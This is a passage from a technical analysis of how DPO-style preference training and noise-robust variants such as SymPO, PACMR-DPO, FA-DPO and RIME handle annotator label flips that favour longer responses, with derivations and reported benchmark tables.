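The assumption that every pair has a certain winner matters even more when the noise has two rates. Under that assumption, a single assumed rate of at least 30% but below 50% is enough for the long-answer annotator in both directions, because it covers the higher rate and overestimating the lower one does no harm. A developer could use this single rate for maths problems with one right answer, without estimating the two rates separately.

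However, if the two responses are equally good, the longer one gets 62.5% of the labels. Correcting for a 30% error rate in both directions raises its false margin to 1.47, compared with 0.81 when correcting for the average rate. At a = 0.8, the false margin has no limit, and training pushes the policy towards always choosing the longer response.

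## Training when the two rates are unknown

Developers who can't estimate the flip rates can still try to limit the harm from flipped labels. They can choose a loss that tolerates flips, learn a weight for each label, or predict the probability that each pair's label is flipped. Nearly all the experiments on these methods used flips that favoured neither response, so we have to work out from the formulas how they would handle an annotator who errs more often in one direction.

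### Losses that cancel out flips

Nishimori and colleagues tested two symmetric losses on language models, the sigmoid loss and the ramp loss:

$$\ell_{\text{sigmoid}}(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{u}}, \qquad \ell_{\text{ramp}}(u) = \max\!\left(0,\ \min\!\left(1,\ \tfrac{1-u}{2}\right)\right).$$

Here ℓ(u) is the loss for an "A" label and ℓ(−u) is the loss for a "B" label, and the two add up to 1. Both stay between 0 and 1, whereas the logistic loss grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in the answer opposite to the label. Symmetric preference optimization (SymPO) is DPO with a symmetric loss in place of the logistic one.

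Because ℓ(−u) = 1 − ℓ(u), the average cost over the flips when A is truly better is

$$(1-\varepsilon_+)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon_+\,\ell(-u) = (1-2\varepsilon_+)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon_+.$$

The constant ε₊ at the end doesn't affect training, so the flips only multiply the clean loss by 1 − 2ε₊. When B is truly better, the factor is 1 − 2ε₋. For the long-answer annotator, comparisons where the longer response is truly better have a weight of 0.90, and those where the shorter one is truly better have a weight of 0.40.

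Unequal weights do no harm if every pair has a certain winner, the model is flexible enough to rank all the pairs correctly, and both error rates are below one half. The correct ranking then minimises the loss on every pair, and the developer doesn't need to know either rate. Zhao and colleagues' Gemma reward model rejected better short responses 52.4% of the time. At that error rate, the weight would be about −0.05, and training would lower the scores of those responses.

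A less flexible model will make some mistakes, and the weights influence which ones. Misranking a pair adds 2.25 times as much to the loss when the longer response is better as when the shorter one is. A crude preference for length therefore gives a lower loss than a crude preference for brevity whenever the longer response is better in more than 31% of the pairs.

The same threshold applies to a single pair on which annotators honestly disagree. The average loss is then

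$$0.90\,\eta\,\ell(u) + 0.40\,(1-\eta)\,\ell(-u) = (1.30\,\eta - 0.40)\,\ell(u) + \text{constant}.$$

The coefficient of ℓ(u) is positive when η is above 0.31, so the loss then favours the longer response. Ordinary training has the same threshold. A symmetric loss doesn't correct the order of any pair for which most recorded choices are wrong.

A symmetric loss also discards the strength of each preference, because the best margin depends only on the sign of the coefficient. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whether the recorded majority is narrow or overwhelming. The ramp loss reaches its minimum at a margin of 1. For two equally good responses, the ramp loss therefore favors the longer one by a margin of at least 1, compared with 0.51 under the logistic loss. At β = 0.1, this multiplies the policy's odds of the longer response by at least 22,000 instead of 165. Real training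 usually stops well short of these optima, but nothing in a symmetric loss makes it stop earlier on a close pair.

Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses can't recover the size of rewards, but prove that a correct ranking is enough for a policy to improve on its reference model. For DPO, the proof uses the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(r,\ \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right),$$

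where r is the true reward. If training has raised the probabilities of better responses by larger factors, the covariance is positive, so the average true reward goes up. The guarantee doesn't say by how much, and it assumes unlimited data as well as the correct ranking. They extend it to asymmetric noise through their Lemma 1, which holds only under balanced presentation.

A developer who knows the gap between the two flip rates can correct the ranking by adding the fixed weights from the previous section. With weights of 0.375 for "A" labels and 0.625 for "B" labels, the coefficient becomes 0.65(η − 0.5), which changes sign at η = 0.5. SymPO doesn't include such weights.

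### How SymPO performed

Nishimori and colleagues first trained reward models on pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The digit itself was the reward, and the labels came from the Bradley-Terry model. They then flipped a share of the 10,000 training labels at random, with the same rate in both directions, and measured how often the model gave the larger digit the higher score:

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
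|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |
| Unhinged | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |

The sigmoid and ramp losses clearly helped, more likely because they reduced memorisation of flipped labels than because the logistic loss has the wrong optimum. With enough data, the logistic loss also ranks pairs correctly under symmetric noise, but the network may have memorised many of the flipped labels during its 100 passes over the data. The sigmoid and ramp losses discourage this because they give almost no gradient to a label that contradicts a confident model. At a margin of −5, an "A" label has a slope of 0.99 under the logistic loss, 0.007 under the sigmoid loss and 0 under the ramp loss.

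The unhinged loss, 1 − u, supports this explanation. It is also symmetric, but its slope is the same at every margin. It did much worse than the other two symmetric losses, so symmetry alone can't explain their advantage.

The language-model experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 20,000 pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback Binarized, again with random label flips at a single rate. GPT-4o-mini compared each generated response with a reference response and chose the more helpful one. The ROPO row uses only one part of Liang and colleagues' method, its loss, which combines the logistic and sigmoid losses.

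| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| ROPO | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| SymPO, ramp | 85.5% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 59.5% |
| SymPO, sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

These gains are smaller than those on MNIST. On UltraFeedback, the sigmoid loss already led DPO by 3 points with no labels flipped, and by 5.2 points with 40% flipped. The averages cover ten rounds of generating responses, so their spread doesn't show how much the results would vary if the models were retrained. The abstract of the 2026 journal version claims only that SymPO has "competitive or higher performance" compared with other robust methods at high noise.

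The comparison with robust DPO is less reliable. In the 2025 appendix, the robust DPO loss has a plus sign where the original has a minus sign, which would turn it into a scaled version of label smoothing. The formula for label smoothing also has its two weights swapped. Without flips, that formula would train a model to prefer the rejected response, yet label smoothing won 84.3% of its comparisons on HH, so the experiments probably used the correct version. The results don't show which version of the robust DPO loss was used. Robust DPO did no better than DPO at 40% flips on UltraFeedback (55.2% against 55.5%), although it clearly beat DPO in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

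### Weights learned during training

SymPO treats all labels alike. Qu and colleagues instead train a second network to weight each label, in a method called PACMR-DPO. Suppose that "A" labels for a pair have a weight of g₊ and "B" labels a weight of g₋. The best margin under weighted DPO is

$$u = \log\frac{q}{1-q} + \log\frac{g_+}{g_-}.$$

The weights therefore restore the clean margin if their ratio equals the true odds, η/(1 − η), divided by the observed odds, q/(1 − q). This result covers two flip rates, even if they vary between pairs. Here is the required ratio for the long-answer annotator and for an annotator who errs 17.5% of the time in both directions:

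| η | g₊/g₋, 17.5% both ways | g₊/g₋, long-answer annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 1.76 | 0.88 |

The weights favour the better response for the symmetric annotator. For the long-answer annotator, they must also discount labels that favour the longer response, even when the two responses are equally good.

The trained network can't do this, because its only inputs are the sum and difference of the two responses' implicit rewards. If the policy gives two responses the same implicit reward, the difference is 0 and the sum is the same whichever response the annotator chose. Both labels then get the same weight, so the ratio is 1 when it should be 0.60. Adding the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses as an input would remove this limit.

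The network would still need a reason to use that input. In the ideal version of the method, its training signal comes from pairs with clean labels. To avoid collecting them, Qu and colleagues reward the policy for judging a pair the same way when the prompt is worded differently:

1. Take a trial training step on the noisy labels with the current weights.
2. Let the resulting policy judge some pairs from the training data. Keep its verdict on a pair if it gives one response a probability of at least 60%.
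3. Translate those prompts into Chinese and back into English, leaving the responses unchanged.
4. Adjust the weighting network to favour labels that make the policy's judgments on the reworded prompts match its earlier verdicts.
5. Take the real training step with the new weights.

Rewording a prompt doesn't change which response is longer, so a policy that always prefers the longer response would make the same choice for both wordings. Checking for consistency across rewordings therefore can't reveal a length bias. It may help with random flips, because a policy that has memorised individual labels could be less consistent when the wording changes.

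Random flips are also what the experiments used. Qu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on TL;DR and Anthropic HH, and GPT-5.1 compared its responses to 800 prompts with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the same noisy labels. These are the shares of comparisons won, with ties not counted as wins:

| Method | TL;DR, 20% flipped | TL;DR, 30% | TL;DR, 40% | HH, 20% flipped | HH, 30% | HH, 40% |
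|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust DPO | 45.4% | 53.6% | 52.4% | 44.5% | 49.9% | 41.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 55.4% | 60.9% | 49.6% | 60.5% | 60.6% | 39.9% |
| Fixed weight σ(m) | 55.0% | 61.5% | 49.4% | 62.6% | 63.9% | 37.5% |
| Weights learned from clean labels | 52.8% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 58.9% | 73.4% | 39.0% |
| PACMR-DPO | 61.6% | 61.1% | 61.1% | 65.1% | 74.0% | 40.6% |

PACMR-DPO is at or near the top in every column, but its lead partly depends on the confidence threshold. On TL;DR with 20% flips, lowering the threshold from 60% to 55% reduced its win rate to 54.6%, and raising it to 70% reduced the win rate to 50.9%. Both are below Dr.DPO's win rate.

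The learned weights usually separated flipped labels from correct ones. On TL;DR with 20% flips, correct labels had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped labels 0.33. On HH with 40% flips, the averages were nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. Even so, PACMR-DPO won 40.6% of its comparisons there, lost about 17%, and tied the rest. Some of its advantage over DPO must therefore come from something other than detecting flips.

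The clean-label row is surprising because PACMR-DPO often did as well without clean labels. Qu and colleagues suggest that the small clean set may not have been representative. Clean labels could matter much more when errors are one-sided, because they would penalise a policy for choosing a longer but worse response. The network would also need length as an input to use that penalty.

### A flip probability for each pair

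Errors tied to length or source depend on a pair's content unless the developer has sorted the labels by that property. Suppose a dataset stores each pair in arbitrary order, and the first response is truly better. The annotator who favors long answers records the second one 5% of the time if the first is longer and 30% of the time if the first is shorter. A method that predicts flip rates from the text could learn this pattern without a developer deciding in advance that length is the problem.

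The logistic regression in *When Human Preferences Flip* makes such predictions for the study's training method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO). If m is the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one, and ε_x is the predicted flip probability for that pair, the loss is

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\right].$$

This is forward correction with a different rate for each pair. At ε_x = 0.5 the label has no effect, and above that the loss pushes the policy towards the rejected response.

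The regression uses the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the policy, and implicit rewards. These values stay the same if the chosen and rejected responses are swapped, so for any given pair the predicted flip rate is the same in both directions. FA-DPO therefore can't learn that an annotator's mistakes favour the longer response.

If 17.5% were the predicted rate for two equally good responses, FA-DPO would give the longer one the same false margin of 0.81 as any other correction with that single rate. Extending the method to one-sided errors takes more than a signed length difference. The regression would need two outputs, one for each direction, and the loss would need to use both:

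$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_{\text{lost}})\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_{\text{gained}}\,\sigma(-m)\right].$$

Here ε_lost is the chance that a true win for the chosen response is recorded as a loss, and ε_gained is the chance that a true loss is recorded as a win. For the long-answer annotator, ε_lost is 5% and ε_gained is 30% when the chosen response is the longer one, and the two values swap when it is the shorter one.

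The experiments used flips that depended on the pair but not on the direction. The study trained a randomly initialised scoring model, built on the same kinds of feature, until the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8. It then flipped the labels of all those pairs and no others. To make the task less artificial, the study let FA-DPO use only the length features when estimating these flips. The table shows results with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranks correctly, and the win rate compares the policy with the model before preference training.

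| Model and dataset | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Pythia-1B, HH Golden | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 78.9% | 56.1% | 68.5% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 78.5% | 35.4% | 59.0% |

These gains are large, but the test strongly favours the method because every label above the threshold is wrong. A regression that identifies those pairs can therefore recover nearly every true label. This may be why FA-DPO's accuracy with Pythia on UltraFeedback was higher at 40% flips (70.8%) than at 10% (67.2%). The long-answer annotator produces no group of pairs in which every label is wrong.

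Without added flips, FA-DPO improved Pythia's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 68.2% to 73.1% but left the win rate almost unchanged (66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO). The flips already in that dataset are unknown, so this result doesn't show whether the regression found real errors.

### When a model checks its own labels

FA-DPO can detect flips only if the policy has already learned something about which responses are better. It therefore starts with a warm-up phase, which relies on the common observation that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. On HH Golden with 20% flips, accuracy was between 77% and 85% without the warm-up and between 97% and 99% with it. The proof that the regression converges quickly also assumes that the policy already predicts the true preferences.

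One-sided errors undermine this strategy. A network can only memorise random flips because they have no pattern, but errors that favour the longer response form a simple pattern across the dataset, which the network may learn as early as it learns anything about quality.

Other methods also use the model's own judgment to decide which labels to trust. RE-PO, from ICLR 2026, alternates between estimating the probability that each label is correct and training with labels weighted by that probability. We can calculate what this approach would do with the long-answer annotator's labels. If a method assumes a flip rate of ε in both directions, its estimate that a label is correct is

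$$c = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon\,\sigma(-m)}.$$

Suppose the model starts with ordinary training and gives the longer of two equally good responses its usual false margin of 0.51. The method then assumes the annotator's average flip rate, 17.5%.

| Label favours | Actual chance that it is correct | Chance according to the method |
|---|---|---|
| The longer response | 76% | 89% |
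| The shorter response | 93% | 74% |

The method gives more weight to the less reliable labels. Training again with these weights raises the false margin from 0.51 to 0.69, and a further round raises it to 0.76. It settles at 0.81, the same value that a single-rate forward correction reaches. The model's predictions agree with the labels because the model learned its preference for length from them.

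Reversing suspicious labels could do more damage than reducing their weight. With an assumed flip rate of 17.5%, a label for the shorter response looks more likely to be wrong than right once the model favours the longer one by more than 1.55. Reversing every such label would erase all the evidence for the shorter response in those pairs.

*PLC-DPO* (2026) does reverse labels, with safeguards. It calibrates the policy's margin relative to the reference model and uses it to treat each label as correct, flipped or tied. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The study reports that the sorting stayed stable in tests with injected noise and ties, and in diagnostics for self-confirmation. This stability can't rule out a length bias, because a model that consistently prefers longer responses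 would also sort labels consistently. A more direct test would add errors that favour longer responses and count how many correct labels favouring shorter ones the method reverses.

### Denoising when errors depend on content

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a method called RIME against several kinds of patterned error. RIME keeps labels that are close to the reward model's prediction and reverses those that strongly contradict it. The tests used simulated robots instead of language models. A scripted teacher compared two stretches of movement, and the robot learned a reward from the labels.

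The table shows RIME's average final score when 30% of the labels were wrong. Higher scores are better, but scores can be compared only within a column.

| Which labels were wrong | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Pairs with the closest predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Similar movements with close predicted rewards | 369 | 295 | 156 |
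| Pairs where the wrong label best matched the reward model | 550 | 408 | 85 |

On HalfCheetah and Quadruped, patterned errors were worse than random ones in every row. The last row comes closest to self-confirmation, because its wrong labels were the ones to which the reward model already assigned the highest probability. With these errors, Quadruped learned almost nothing, but Walker did better than with random errors. The individual scores are uncertain because each result comes from only five runs, which differed widely.

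Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't try to detect wrong labels. RIME fell short of the best method in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. On HalfCheetah, SURF, which creates extra labels from its own reward model, was often the worst of the four. Li and colleagues suggest that these extra labels may amplify the teacher's errors, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

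None of these errors favoured a property such as length. The study assumes that swapping the two movements leaves the chance of a flip unchanged. Its formula for one type of error breaks this assumption. That formula uses the forces at the robot's joints, and it makes flips more likely when the movement with the larger forces comes first. But it doesn't depend on which movement is truly better, so it doesn't describe a teacher who favours large forces.

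The study also used AI judges as teachers, and the results show that the overall error rate may be a poor guide to how well the learner performs. In a pole-balancing task, a small Qwen model mislabelled 45.8% of the pairs, mostly ones with similar images. The learner still scored −201, compared with −2,237 after random flips at the same rate. A larger Qwen model mislabelled only 7% of the pairs, but the learner scored −158, worse than the −22 it scored with random flips. Li and colleagues ran the larger model only once, so that reversal may be due to chance.
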